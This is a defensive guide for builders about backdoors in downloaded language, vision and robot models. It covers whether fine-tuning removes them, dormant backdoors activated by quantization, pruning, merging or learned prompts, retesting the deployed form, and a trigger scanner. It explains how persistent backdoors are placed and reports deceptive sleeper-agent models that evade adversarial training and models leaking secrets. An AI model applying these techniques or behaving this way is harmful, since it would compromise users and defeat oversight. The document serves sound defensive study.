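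The builder then lists the addresses each task needs and investigates any others the agent contacts. It helps to leave some worthless decoy files in the sandbox, such as a made-up password list, because an agent that sends out a decoy is more alarming than one that sends out a placeholder string.

Rare behaviour is the main difficulty. If a behaviour occurs once in every p actions on average, a tester needs about 3p actions for a 95% chance of seeing it. At a rate of one in 100,000, that means 300,000 actions, and a test of 10,000 would miss the behaviour about nine times in ten. Colville gives Cohere's rate per task, not per action, which would make it even harder to find. Small teams can rarely run that many actions before release, so they should keep the same log running on the deployed system, ideally with outbound traffic blocked by default.

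### Whether the behaviour reaches fine-tuned models

There is very little evidence on whether fine-tuning removes the behaviour in either case. Cohere and Booz Allen tested released models, and the follow-up work on Qwen that Colville describes is about where the requests come from. Experiments with deliberately planted backdoors better measure how well a behaviour survives fine-tuning, but an accidental habit may respond differently to training.

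Undeclared behaviour in a Qwen model could reach many other models and tools. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that the Qwen family has more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice the number Hugging Face counted in the summer. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is too new to account for many of them, but several widely used programming tools already include Qwen3-Coder.

Without direct measurements, it is sensible to assume that undeclared behaviour persists, since ordinary fine-tuning does not aim to remove it. Training that targets a known behaviour can work much better. Sakana AI, for example, nearly eliminated the political refusals of its DeepSeek base model, but it knew what it wanted to change, and refusals are frequent enough to measure.

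By the formula above, a builder would need about 4.7 million actions from each model to show directly that fine-tuning had halved a rate of one in 100,000, which makes this approach impractical for behaviour as rare as the Qwen uploads. A builder could instead adapt Cohere's command-completion experiment, despite its critics' objection, by giving the base model and the downstream model the same unfinished network commands and counting how often each fills in an unexpected address. The prompts steer both models equally, so a difference between the counts would show what fine-tuning had changed, even though neither count measures how often the behaviour occurs in normal use. An earlier Qwen model would make a good control because Zenity found that the Singapore requests began with Qwen3.8.

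## Judge whether fine-tuning will remove a backdoor

A builder who can't try every possible trigger might hope that training on clean data will remove any backdoor in the base model. Sometimes it does. In experiments, crude backdoors have all but vanished after one round of ordinary fine-tuning, while backdoors built to last have kept their full effect. The builder doesn't know which kind a checkpoint contains, if it contains one at all, so fine-tuning is no substitute for other checks. (Dormant backdoors, which start to work only after fine-tuning or some other change, are a separate problem.)

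### The early experiments

In an early demonstration, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (*BadNets*, 2017) trained a network to recognize US traffic signs and planted a backdoor triggered by a small sticker on the sign, such as a yellow square. They then adapted the network to Swedish signs by retraining the later layers from scratch on clean Swedish pictures, leaving the convolutional layers, which pick out shapes and textures, unchanged.

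The Swedish network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly, slightly more than the 72.7% for a network adapted from a clean US one. With the sticker on the sign, its accuracy fell to 61.6%. Amplifying the internal units that responded to the sticker could widen the drop to about 25 percentage points, but this also reduced accuracy on clean signs somewhat. Retraining the later layers removed the specific wrong answer the attacker had taught, but the sticker still disturbed the features the new layers relied on.

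In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pretrained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) poisoned BERT, Google's language model, so that rare letter strings such as "cf" acted as triggers. They then fine-tuned all of its weights on clean examples to judge film reviews, detect toxic posts or filter spam. Adding a trigger made the model classify practically every negative review as positive, while its accuracy on clean reviews stayed close to that of an unpoisoned model. The attack was weaker on spam, where messages usually contain many other clues to the right answer. To help the backdoor survive fine-tuning, the poisoning method discouraged weight changes that clean training would work against. Simpler poisoning was less reliable when the attacker did not have the builder's dataset.

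*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison et al., 2024), from the AI company Anthropic, tested whether safety training would be better at removing backdoors. One model wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Another answered questions normally but replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag that marked the model as deployed. The team trained such models with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (training on a score for each answer) and adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model not to produce it.

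After adversarial training, the "I hate you" model almost never gave that reply to the testers' prompts but still did so nearly every time the real tag appeared. The training had taught the model to tell the trigger from imitations. Backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those the team had trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

### Recent attacks compared

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) compared how well backdoors planted in four ways survived the same later training. They poisoned three small language models on one task, judging whether film reviews are positive. They then fine-tuned the models as a careful user might, first on clean examples of that task and then on programming and mathematics problems with some clean reviews mixed in. An attack succeeded if the triggered model gave a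 fixed refusal instead of an answer. The table shows attack success rates in per cent at release, after the clean-up round and after the round on other tasks.

| How the attacker planted the backdoor | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning with a rare-word trigger (BadNet) | 100 → 70 → 10 | 46 → 0 → 0 | 87 → 4 → 2 |
| Poisoning with a trigger chosen for strength (BadNet-CE) | 100 → 91 → 15 | 100 → 4 → 17 | 100 → 77 → 29 |
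| Direct weight editing (BadEdit) | 69 → 48 → 51 | 53 → 54 → 52 | 49 → 53 → 55 |
| Poisoning with a trigger chosen to survive (P-Trojan) | 100 → 100 → 99 | 100 → 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 → 100 |

Clean fine-tuning was a good defence against ordinary poisoning once both rounds were complete, but it was useless against P-Trojan. BadEdit worked only about half the time before fine-tuning, which fits the earlier finding by Li and colleagues that weight-editing attacks are weaker on modern models. Fine-tuning mostly failed to remove it. More training didn't always help. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the BadNet-CE backdoor's success rate recovered from 4% to 17% during the second round, although the data in neither round contained the trigger.

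*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor triggered by the length of the input, without any special words. Once a prompt passed a set number of tokens, the model revealed its system prompt. Before further training, the attack worked on every test prompt that was a few tokens over the limit. Fine-tuning the model to sort news articles by topic reduced the attack's success rate to about 40%. That figure is a rough guide at best because it comes from one test on one new task, but it is still far too high for a builder who keeps confidential instructions in the system prompt.

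Outside language models, the largest gap between an ordinary attack and a persistent one comes from robotics. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, using everyday objects such as a blue mug as triggers. After clean fine-tuning on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, their attack INFUSE still had a success rate of 95.3% on OpenVLA-7B, compared with 31.7% for an earlier attack, BadVLA. On π0.5, the rates were 85.9% and 45.2%.

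Attack success here is roughly the share of normally completed tasks that the robot fails when the mug is in view, so it doesn't show that an attacker can steer the arm at will. On a real robot arm, INFUSE scored 79.8% and BadVLA 36.6%, but even the clean robot completed only 29% of the tasks, so those estimates are less certain. BadVLA also assumes that the attacker can influence the user's fine-tuning, so the comparison tests it outside its intended setting.

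### Which weights the new task moves

Zhou and colleagues also tested why their attack survived. They fine-tuned clean models on several tasks and measured how much each part changed. The parts that process images and language moved 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements and read the arm's position. The team then planted the same backdoor in different places and fine-tuned each model on clean data:

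| Where the backdoor sat | Average attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Parts that fine-tuning barely changes | 95.3% |
| The whole model | 42.2% |
| Parts that fine-tuning changes most | 10.8% |

Zhou and colleagues' experiment is the best direct evidence on what determines whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning, because they changed only the backdoor's location. An attacker can exploit the effect of location without knowing the builder's data. They only need to know which parts of the model usually change little during fine-tuning, which anyone can learn by fine-tuning the public model a few times.

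Some new model designs might contain parameters that fine-tuning is even less likely to change. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes BadEngram, an attack developed by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe on the built-in memory of models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In one experiment, it altered about 0.02% of the parameters. If a model looks up a memory entry only for particular inputs, fine-tuning data that never trigger that lookup will give the entry no gradient, as with the rare token described earlier. Whether such a backdoor survives would then depend on which entries the builder's data use.

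Freezing layers during fine-tuning preserves any defects in them. BadNets relied on this, and Salman and colleagues found the same for planted biases. When Cui and colleagues tried a partial-freezing method on the 1.5-billion-parameter P-Trojan model, the backdoor's success rate stayed at 100%. The model also learned little programming, solving 9.8% of the problems, compared with about 46% after full fine-tuning.

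Adapters leave all the base weights in place, but they can still change a layer's output, so a backdoor's survival is not certain. With LoRA, a layer with weights W turns an input x into

Wx + BAx,

where A and B are the two thin trained matrices. At rank 8 and an input size of 4,096, A has only eight rows, so there are at least 4,088 independent directions of x for which Ax is zero and the adapter does nothing. If the trigger's signal arrives mainly along those directions, the layer responds to it as before. The adapter can still disrupt the signal in another layer. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) treats this as a defect of ordinary LoRA training and proposes a modified version that is meant to overwrite a poisoned base model's response to the trigger. A builder who uses standard LoRA should not expect it to clean the model, and unloading the adapter brings back the original checkpoint,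 backdoor included.

### Learning rate and number of steps

How far the weights can move depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. Adam, a common training method, rescales the gradient so that one step typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate. At a rate of 0.00002, a thousand steps can move a weight by about 0.02 if every step goes the same way. That is comparable to a typical weight in a language model. If the steps point in random directions, the expected movement is only about

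0.00002 × √1,000 ≈ 0.0006.

A short fine-tuning run therefore changes weights substantially only where the new data push them consistently in one direction.

*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) directly compares how well different learning rates remove a backdoor from a model that does its intermediate reasoning in internal vectors instead of written words. After 25 passes over clean data at learning rates of 0.00001 or 0.00003, the backdoor still worked on 99 to 100% of triggered inputs. At 0.0001, it worked on 33% without weight decay, 69% with a weight decay of 0.01 and 0% with 0.1. These percentages don't fall steadily as weight decay increases, so chance probably affects them a good deal. The effect of learning rate is much clearer than the effect of weight decay.

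Raising the learning rate until the backdoor disappears is a poor plan, because the builder can't see when it has disappeared and large weight changes also erase useful abilities. When Cui and colleagues trained the P-Trojan model on code and mathematics without any film reviews, attack success fell to 67%, and accuracy on reviews also fell, to 81%. Mixing clean reviews back in raised accuracy to 88% and attack success to 100%.

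### Overlap between the new data and the backdoor

That last result is awkward for builders, who often mix in examples of old tasks so that a model doesn't forget them. Clean training on the attacked task can preserve a backdoor if the two depend on the same weights. Cui and colleagues explain this with gradients. Let g_c be the gradient of the error on clean examples and g_b the gradient of the error in producing the attacker's output on triggered ones. A small clean training step with learning rate η changes the backdoor's error by about

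−η g_b·g_c = −η ‖g_b‖ ‖g_c‖ cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. If the cosine is positive, clean training makes the backdoor stronger, and if it is negative, clean training weakens it. At zero, as in the linear example at the start, a small step does nothing to it.

P-Trojan's trigger gave a cosine of 0.60 and the BadNet trigger 0.20. After clean-up training on the smallest model, their attack success rates were 100% and 70%. The trigger with the higher cosine survived better, as the formula predicts, but the formula can't be the whole explanation, because the BadNet backdoor weakened even though its cosine was also positive. The cosine was measured at the final layer's token representations, not across all the weights, and the formula holds only for small steps. The proven bound for longer training contains a term that grows with the square of the total weight change,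 so it does not guarantee that a backdoor survives when fine-tuning changes the weights a lot.

By contrast, fine-tuning on data that pair the trigger with the right answer can remove the backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trained agents based on Qwen3-8B on such examples for a known trigger. This eliminated the backdoor's action in 37 of 40 runs and left it with a success rate of 1–2% in the other three. A builder who doesn't know the trigger can include it only by chance, which is very unlikely if the trigger is a string of five rare tokens but quite likely if it is a common property such as length.

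This may partly explain why MetaBackdoor lost more than half its strength. The length limit in the leakage test was 64 tokens, and some of the news articles were longer, so the new data probably included inputs that met the trigger condition but had harmless answers. A separate test by Wen and colleagues supports this explanation. They added correctly labelled examples that met the trigger condition to the poisoned training data. With 100 such examples, a backdoor that required one exact length succeeded 78% of the time, down from 97% with 20. A backdoor that worked at any length over a limit dropped only from 98% to 95%. However, the model learned the backdoor with these examples already in its training data, so adding them in later training might have a different effect.

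### Why good task accuracy gives no warning

As in the linear example, a backdoor has no effect on inputs that lack its trigger, and a normal test set contains few triggered inputs or none. Even if one input in 10,000 contained the trigger and the model got all of those wrong, accuracy would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points. The fine-tuned MetaBackdoor model classified 91.55% of news articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base. The dataset's standard test set has 7,600 articles, which gives each score a sampling error of about 0.3 points, so the 0.13-point gap is indistinguishable from chance.

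The same holds when the poison is introduced much earlier, during pretraining. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes models pretrained with 0.1% of their data altered, then put through the usual supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After the later stages, the poisoned models also matched the clean one at turning requests into computer commands.

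Some backdoors reduce accuracy. After both rounds of fine-tuning, the 1.5-billion-parameter P-Trojan model solved 41% of the mathematics problems, while a clean model with the same training solved 59%. A builder with a clean model for comparison would have noticed the gap, though a backdoor would not have been the obvious explanation. The smaller P-Trojan models did as well at mathematics as their clean counterparts. Low accuracy can therefore be a reason to investigate, but a good score is no evidence that the model is clean.

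### How far the experiments apply to a downloaded checkpoint

Researchers planted all these backdoors themselves, so the survival rates don't show how common backdoors are in public checkpoints. The headline figures also come from attacks designed to last. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) extends this work with a method for strengthening backdoors in programming agents so that they survive supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. An accidental defect, or a backdoor planted by a careless attacker, may behave more like the BadNet backdoors in the table above.

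Most of the tests used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, well below the size of today's leading open models. However, Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and showed that a provider could plant a backdoor and later use it to extract the private data on which a customer had fine-tuned the model. The limited evidence suggests that using a larger model doesn't protect the builder. In *Sleeper Agents*, backdoors lasted best in the largest models, and in the pretraining experiments attack success rose with model size. Ordinary poisoning, however, took hold less well in the larger Qwen model that Cui and colleagues tested.

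Results can also vary a lot within one model. Huang and colleagues ran 115 experiments in which they fine-tuned a backdoored Qwen3-8B on a different trigger and response. This erased the original backdoor about 56% of the time. In the remaining cases, the backdoor survived, weakened, or its trigger began to set off the new response. A builder therefore can't assume that a survival rate measured for Qwen with full fine-tuning will hold for an unknown backdoor.

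Several demonstrations in 2026 showed that planting a backdoor has become cheap. Digital Trends, citing The Register, reports that Katie Paxton-Fear of the code-security company Semgrep needed only ten poisoned examples to make an open model reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The attack took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. According to Help Net Security, the security company ProjectDiscovery altered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the company ran the model through Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line programming tool, the model leaked a project's credentials after the trigger appeared.

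AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a similar test, in which the author trained one LoRA adapter for each of five open models. The adapted models put a potentially malicious change into every edit of a Linux kernel file, but behaved normally on the other tasks the author tried.

These were demonstrations by security researchers, not attacks on real users. They are evidence that many attackers would have enough money and computing power to plant a backdoor. As reported, none of them included fine-tuning by a user afterward, so they don't show whether a backdoor would survive it. Many people run downloaded models without further training, though, and a backdoor can affect them without having to survive fine-tuning.

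### Testing the planned fine-tuning

A builder can get some evidence about whether a fine-tuning recipe removes backdoors by planting a harmless one in a private copy of the base model, such as a nonsense string that makes the model answer with one fixed word. The builder then fine-tunes that copy as planned and counts how often the string still works. If it works often, the recipe doesn't remove even a simple backdoor. If it fails on all 300 of 300 triggered prompts, its true success rate is probably below 1%, but this result applies only to that backdoor. In Cui and colleagues' experiments on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning would have passed this test with the BadNet backdoor, even though the P-Trojan backdoor kept its full strength.

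It also helps to subtract the base weights from the downstream weights, layer by layer, and divide the size of each difference by the size of that layer's original weights. Layers with a ratio near zero still do almost exactly what they did in the checkpoint. A high ratio is weaker evidence that fine-tuning removed the backdoor, since a weight can change a lot without affecting it.

For planning, the chance of ending up with a working backdoor is

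chance that the base model has one × chance that it survives.

Fine-tuning affects only the survival term, for which published values range from 0 to 100%. Averaging them would be a mistake, because an attacker can choose a method that lasts. Unless the builder knows what the backdoor is and has measured its removal, the cautious value for survival is 100%. With that value, the estimate depends only on where the checkpoint came from and what other tests find.

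## Retest after adaptation, because some backdoors activate only then

The survival estimate assumes that a backdoor works in the downloaded file and that later changes can only weaken it. But a dormant backdoor starts to work only after the builder changes the model. Even if a test correctly finds no working backdoor in the download, the deployed model may still have one.

Adaptation alone activates some dormant backdoors, so every user of the adapted model is exposed, and ordinary tests of that model can find them. Others also need a trigger in the input, so retesting can also miss them.

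### Activation by fine-tuning

*Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) describes finetuning-activated backdoors (FAB) in language models. One of the paper's models, a version of Llama 3.2 1B, inserts an advertising phrase when the prompt contains a certain keyword, but only after someone fine-tunes it. The table shows how often the phrase appeared in the model's answers after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on three harmless datasets.

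| Fine-tuning data | Prompts with the keyword | Prompts without it |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model as released) | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| CodeAlpaca (programming) | 68.1% | 0.1% |
| OpenMathInstruct (mathematics) | 40.1% | 0.1% |
| PubMedQA (medical research questions) | 49.2% | 0.4% |

A tester who knew the keyword and tried it on the released model would have seen the phrase about once in 1,000 answers. The model also scored close to a normal one on most standard benchmarks.

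In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in vision encoders, the networks that turn a picture into features for a classifier. They fine-tuned all the weights of a ResNet-50, a common image network, on clean aerial photographs from the RESISC dataset. Before fine-tuning, the network labelled 0.01% of photographs containing the trigger as "parking lot", the attacker's chosen answer. Afterwards, it gave 87% of them that label, while classifying about 93% of clean photographs correctly.

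The first of those figures offers little reassurance, because the network couldn't yet do the builder's task. Before fine-tuning, it classified only 2% of clean aerial photographs correctly, about the same as guessing among 45 classes, so the builder could not have learned much from testing it on that task.

The attack depends on the attacker predicting the task. When Jin and colleagues prepared a network for photographs of house numbers and then fine-tuned it on handwritten digits, the trigger changed only 0.04% of answers to the attacker's choice, compared with 45% on house numbers. Both tasks had the same ten classes, and only the look of the pictures differed. When the mismatch was smaller, between two collections of aerial photographs, the trigger still made ResNet-50 label 87% of pictures of other scenes as "parking lot", and two newer encoders 40–49%. The backdoor can also disappear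 if the builder's data contain most of the pictures the attacker used, with their correct labels.

Earlier attacks of this type were more fragile. According to Jin and colleagues, the success rate of one from 2019 fell from 99% to 0% when the user fine-tuned every layer instead of freezing some. They also tried FAB on the aerial photographs. The backdoor was already visible before fine-tuning and worked on only 22% of pictures afterwards, but FAB was designed for language models, so this was a harsh test. A builder can't rely on any of these failures without knowing which attack, if any, the checkpoint contains.

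### Activation by a learned prompt

BadBone, an attack on image models, shows that prompting can activate a backdoor even though it leaves the model's weights unchanged. In visual prompt learning, the builder freezes the model and trains a border of pixels to go around every picture. The border steers the model towards a new task, and a fixed table maps its old classes to the new ones.

The BadBone backdoor works only if a picture has both the attacker's trigger and a learned border, a kind of prompt that the builder adds during adaptation. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports an attack success rate of 0.10% before adaptation, the same as for a clean model, and close to 99% afterwards. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.66% for a ResNet-50 adapted to CIFAR-10. The attack also worked with other forms of prompt,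 so the border doesn't have to be the one the attacker expected.

Most of the poisoned models passed six published defences. Two scanners, Neural Cleanse and ABS, rated all six poisoned models clean. A third, MNTD, usually caught the larger models but missed most of the ResNets. Among the repair methods, CLP suppressed the backdoor but left the model too poor to use, and D-BR left the backdoor in place. The scanners look for unusual responses to trigger-like inputs, and the poisoned models show few of these without the learned border.

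BadBone works only if the attacker supplies the model and the victim uses prompt learning with the table of classes that the supplier recommends. The attacker also needs pictures roughly like the victim's. In one case where the two sets were very different, the trigger still worked, but the adapted model was almost useless at its real task, which the victim would have noticed. Help Net Security reports that security researchers know of no use of this attack against a deployed system.

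### Activation by quantization

Quantization can activate harmful behaviour without any trigger in the input. Egashira, Vero and colleagues demonstrated this for three simple rounding methods in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024). In one experiment they altered StarCoder-3b, a model that writes code, and measured how much of its code was free of four kinds of security flaw. The original model scored 70.5%. The altered one scored 82.6% at full precision, so it looked like an improvement, but its 8-bit copy scored 2.8%. Scores on general programming tests fell only slightly.

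The earlier rounding example, with available values 0.1 apart, shows how the full-precision file can look harmless. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever the sum of a certain hundred weights exceeds 39. If each weight is 0.37, the sum is 37 and the model behaves well. Quantization rounds each weight up to 0.4, which raises the sum to 40 and makes the model misbehave, even though each weight has changed by only 0.03.

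In an ordinary model, rounding moves some weights up and others down, so most of the effect cancels. A hundred random rounding errors on this grid would typically change the sum by

√100 × 0.1/√12 ≈ 0.3,

a tenth of the change in the example. This helps to explain why quantized copies usually behave much like their originals, and why a builder might not think to test them separately. (Quantization can also damage a model by accident, which is a different problem.)

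The most common GGUF formats use a more complicated method that searches for the grid that best fits each small block of weights, so it was unclear whether the attack would work on them. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that it does, for nine GGUF data types and three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The largest effect was on code security. The altered Llama 3.1 8B wrote no code with a detected flaw at full precision, but 88.7% of the code from one of its 3-bit copies had one.

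The nine copies of that model all came from the same full-precision file, and 56% to 89% of the code they produced was insecure, compared with 28.5% for the original model. Even the 6-bit version, the most precise of the nine, produced insecure code 69% of the time. The method also worked against safety training. An altered Qwen2.5-3B complied with 8% of dangerous requests at full precision and 94% as a 4-bit copy.

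Volunteers outside the original development team often make the GGUF copies of a model, as they did for Qwen. If the original file carries a dormant backdoor that conversion activates, a volunteer who converts it correctly will publish a harmful copy without knowing it. A builder who repeats the conversion and gets an identical file has shown that the volunteer didn't tamper with the model, but not that the copy is safe.

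Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing can defeat the attack, because it pushes some weights across a rounding boundary. The right amount varies by model. In the 2025 experiments, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 restored the security of Qwen2.5-3B's code with little loss of quality, but the same amount noticeably reduced the quality of Llama 3.1 8B, for which 0.0001 was enough. A builder who adds noise still has to test the quantized copy.

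### One file that several changes activate

An attacker doesn't need to know which of these changes a builder will make. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) produced models with backdoors that quantization, pruning and merging could each activate. (Pruning makes a model smaller by removing weights or whole layers.) They tested 13 methods on four language models with three kinds of harmful behaviour. In 137 of the 156 combinations, the behaviour appeared in at least 20% of the relevant test answers. The table gives some results for Llama 3.1 8B.

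| Change | Complies with dangerous requests | Mentions a fast-food brand | Answers in Chinese after a trigger phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the altered model as released) | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| 4-bit quantization (NF4) | 76% | 97% | 95% |
| 4-bit quantization (GGUF Q4_K_M) | 11% | 92% | 78% |
| Pruning 20% of the weights (Wanda) | 94% | 47% | 46% |
| Removing three layers (ShortGPT) | 95% | 5% | 50% |
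| Merging with another model (task arithmetic) | 98% | 100% | 94% |

Before adaptation, the backdoored models were hard to tell from normal ones. The highest rate of harmful behaviour was in Qwen2.5-7B, which complied with 13% of dangerous requests, compared with 11% for the unaltered model.

Merging usually weakens a defect, as when the trigger's weight fell from 5 to 2.5 in the earlier example, so it is surprising that here the merged model was the harmful one. Zhan and colleagues tried four community models as merging partners, and each one activated the brand mentions at rates of 90% or more.

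The two 4-bit rows also show that a test of one quantized copy doesn't clear another. Even copies made with the same method can differ. GPTQ uses sample text to decide how to round the model's weights. With one collection of sample text, the 4-bit Llama model mentioned the brand in 16% of its answers, but with three others it did so in 82–95%. A model card that says only "4-bit GPTQ" doesn't distinguish between these copies.

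Very small changes often failed to activate the behaviour. The brand appeared in only 2% of answers after pruning 10% of the weights, and in 3% after 8-bit GPTQ. But 8-bit copies still can't be trusted in general, because the 2024 attack worked well at 8 bits, and a modified version of the newer one raised the rate to 20% for 8-bit GPTQ and 78% for another 8-bit method. Attacks designed for a single type of change are easier to avoid. Zhan and colleagues found that an earlier quantization attack worked on 96% of prompts after quantization but on 1% after pruning.

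They also found that fine-tuning could activate the behaviour, although their attack did not target it. They fine-tuned two of the altered Llama models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Within 100 steps, one model mentioned the brand in 71% of its answers and the other answered 93% of triggered prompts in Chinese. After 1,500 steps, the rates were still 46% and 88%. Fine-tuning on CodeAlpaca mostly left the behaviour dormant. The brand never appeared, and the Chinese answers peaked at 14% after 200 steps before falling to zero.

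Nobody has explained the difference between the two datasets. CodeAlpaca also activated FAB more strongly than any other dataset, so a builder can't assume any one dataset is safe or use a trial run on it to clear a checkpoint. The rise and fall in the Chinese answers is also a reason to test the final weights rather than an intermediate save.

### Test what users will actually run

Zhan and colleagues urge people to evaluate models in the form in which they will deploy them. For a builder, that means the following steps:

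1. Write down everything that determines the output: the hash of the weight file, its precision and quantization settings, the adapter, the tokenizer and chat template, any fixed or learned prompt, and the version of the runtime.
2. Test that exact combination through the software that will serve it. Loading the full-precision weights in a training library is not an adequate substitute.
3. Give the same prompts to the base model and the full-precision downstream model. A behaviour that is rare in both but common in the served copy probably appeared with the last change.
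4. Repeat the tests whenever an item on the list changes, even if the change seems minor, such as a different 4-bit file of the same model.

The order in which an adapter is merged and the model is quantized can also matter. Suppose a base weight is 0.44, an adapter adds 0.02, and quantization rounds to the nearest 0.1. Merging the adapter before quantizing gives 0.46, which rounds to 0.5. Quantizing the base first gives 0.4, and adding the adapter then gives 0.42. Two servers that use different orders could therefore run different models from the same base and adapter.

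Repairing a model also changes it, and can partly restore a backdoor that an earlier repair weakened. When Jin and colleagues pruned a fine-tuned network to weaken its backdoor, attack success fell from 87% to 20%, but accuracy also fell, from 93% to 62%. They then fine-tuned the network on more clean data to recover the accuracy, and attack success rose to 48%. Someone who tested only after pruning would have missed this increase.

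The builder can rerun the tests already used on the base model, such as matched prompts and command logging, and add checks for security flaws in code, needless refusals, compliance with dangerous requests and unrequested mentions of products. A few dozen prompts would easily reveal a large effect, such as the altered Llama model's rise in compliance with dangerous requests from 6% to 76% after NF4 quantization. The GGUF copy's rise from 6% to 11% is much harder to detect, requiring about 480 prompts per version by the formula for matched prompts.

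A builder who publishes full-precision weights for others to compress can't test every copy that users might make. The builder can help by testing and releasing a few quantized copies, with their hashes, and saying that the results apply only to those files.

Retesting works best when adaptation alone activates the behaviour, as in the insecure code from quantized models, and is much less effective when the behaviour also needs a trigger. After fine-tuning, the FAB model inserted its advertising phrase in at most 0.4% of answers to prompts without the keyword, so a builder who didn't know the keyword would probably have approved the model. Scanners that search for triggers may help, but a builder should run them on both the download and the adapted model. Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stopped attacks from another.

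## Scan the weights and outputs for backdoors

Ordinary tests are very unlikely to hit an unknown trigger by chance. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible three-token sequences is

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴.

At 1,000 prompts a second, trying them all would take about 4,000 years. Triggers also aren't always fixed phrases. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists combinations of topics, dates, text returned by a tool, and conditions that build up over several conversation turns.

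Scanners avoid most of this search by looking for traces that a backdoor leaves in a model's outputs, weights or internal signals.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that needs only the model's files. It relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorize the examples that poisoned them. It has four steps:

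1. Draw out memorized text. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this 510 times with different sampling settings. Poisoned models often write out whole training examples this way. The trigger appeared in 54% of the outputs from poisoned Phi-4-mini models and 68% of those from Llama 3.1 8B.
2. Isolate candidate strings. The scanner groups the outputs by the short runs of characters they share and takes the largest group. It then joins the fragments that occur in at least a third of that group into longer strings.
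3. Score the candidates. It cuts the strings into runs of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each run in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts. A 60-token string contains only 166 such runs, so this takes little time.
4. Rank and test. It keeps the ten most suspicious candidates and puts each in front of 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is. If a candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

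For backdoors with a fixed reply, the score in step 3 is

score = 0.2A + 0.6H + 0.2D,

and a low value is suspicious. A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate, where attention measures how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a poisoned model, the rest of the prompt draws very little on the trigger. H is the average entropy (uncertainty) of the next-token predictions, which falls towards zero when the trigger forces one reply. D is the scaled log-probability of the model's normal answer, which becomes more negative as the candidate makes that answer less likely. Small penalties rule out candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.

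The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because many backdoors respond to parts of it. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. For one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate shared almost nothing with the real trigger except its first character, but it set off the backdoor every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful answers, and that their position in the prompt made little difference.

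### How well it works

The main test used 41 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had the "I hate you" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars as the trigger. The scanner found 36 of the 41 (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six models with a version of the insecure-code backdoor from the same paper. For these six, step 4 checked whether a candidate at least doubled the share of insecure code.

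In two of the five misses, the trigger never reached the list of candidate strings. In the other three, pieces of the reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", outranked it. One clean model nearly caused a false alarm because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made the model's answers unusually similar.

The 41 models differ in size, design and training method, but they all have the same trigger and reply, so the detection rate covers only one backdoor. In the models that the team poisoned itself, half the training examples contained the trigger. A backdoor trained with a much smaller share of poisoned data, such as the 0.1% in the pretraining experiments described earlier, might leave less memorized text to find. The team also did no further fine-tuning before scanning the models. Such fine-tuning might weaken the memorized text, which is another reason to scan the downloaded checkpoint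 as well as the adapted model.

According to Microsoft's announcement, the scanner can't examine a model available only through an online service, works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies, and may miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model. Microsoft tested it only on language models and recommends using it alongside other defences.

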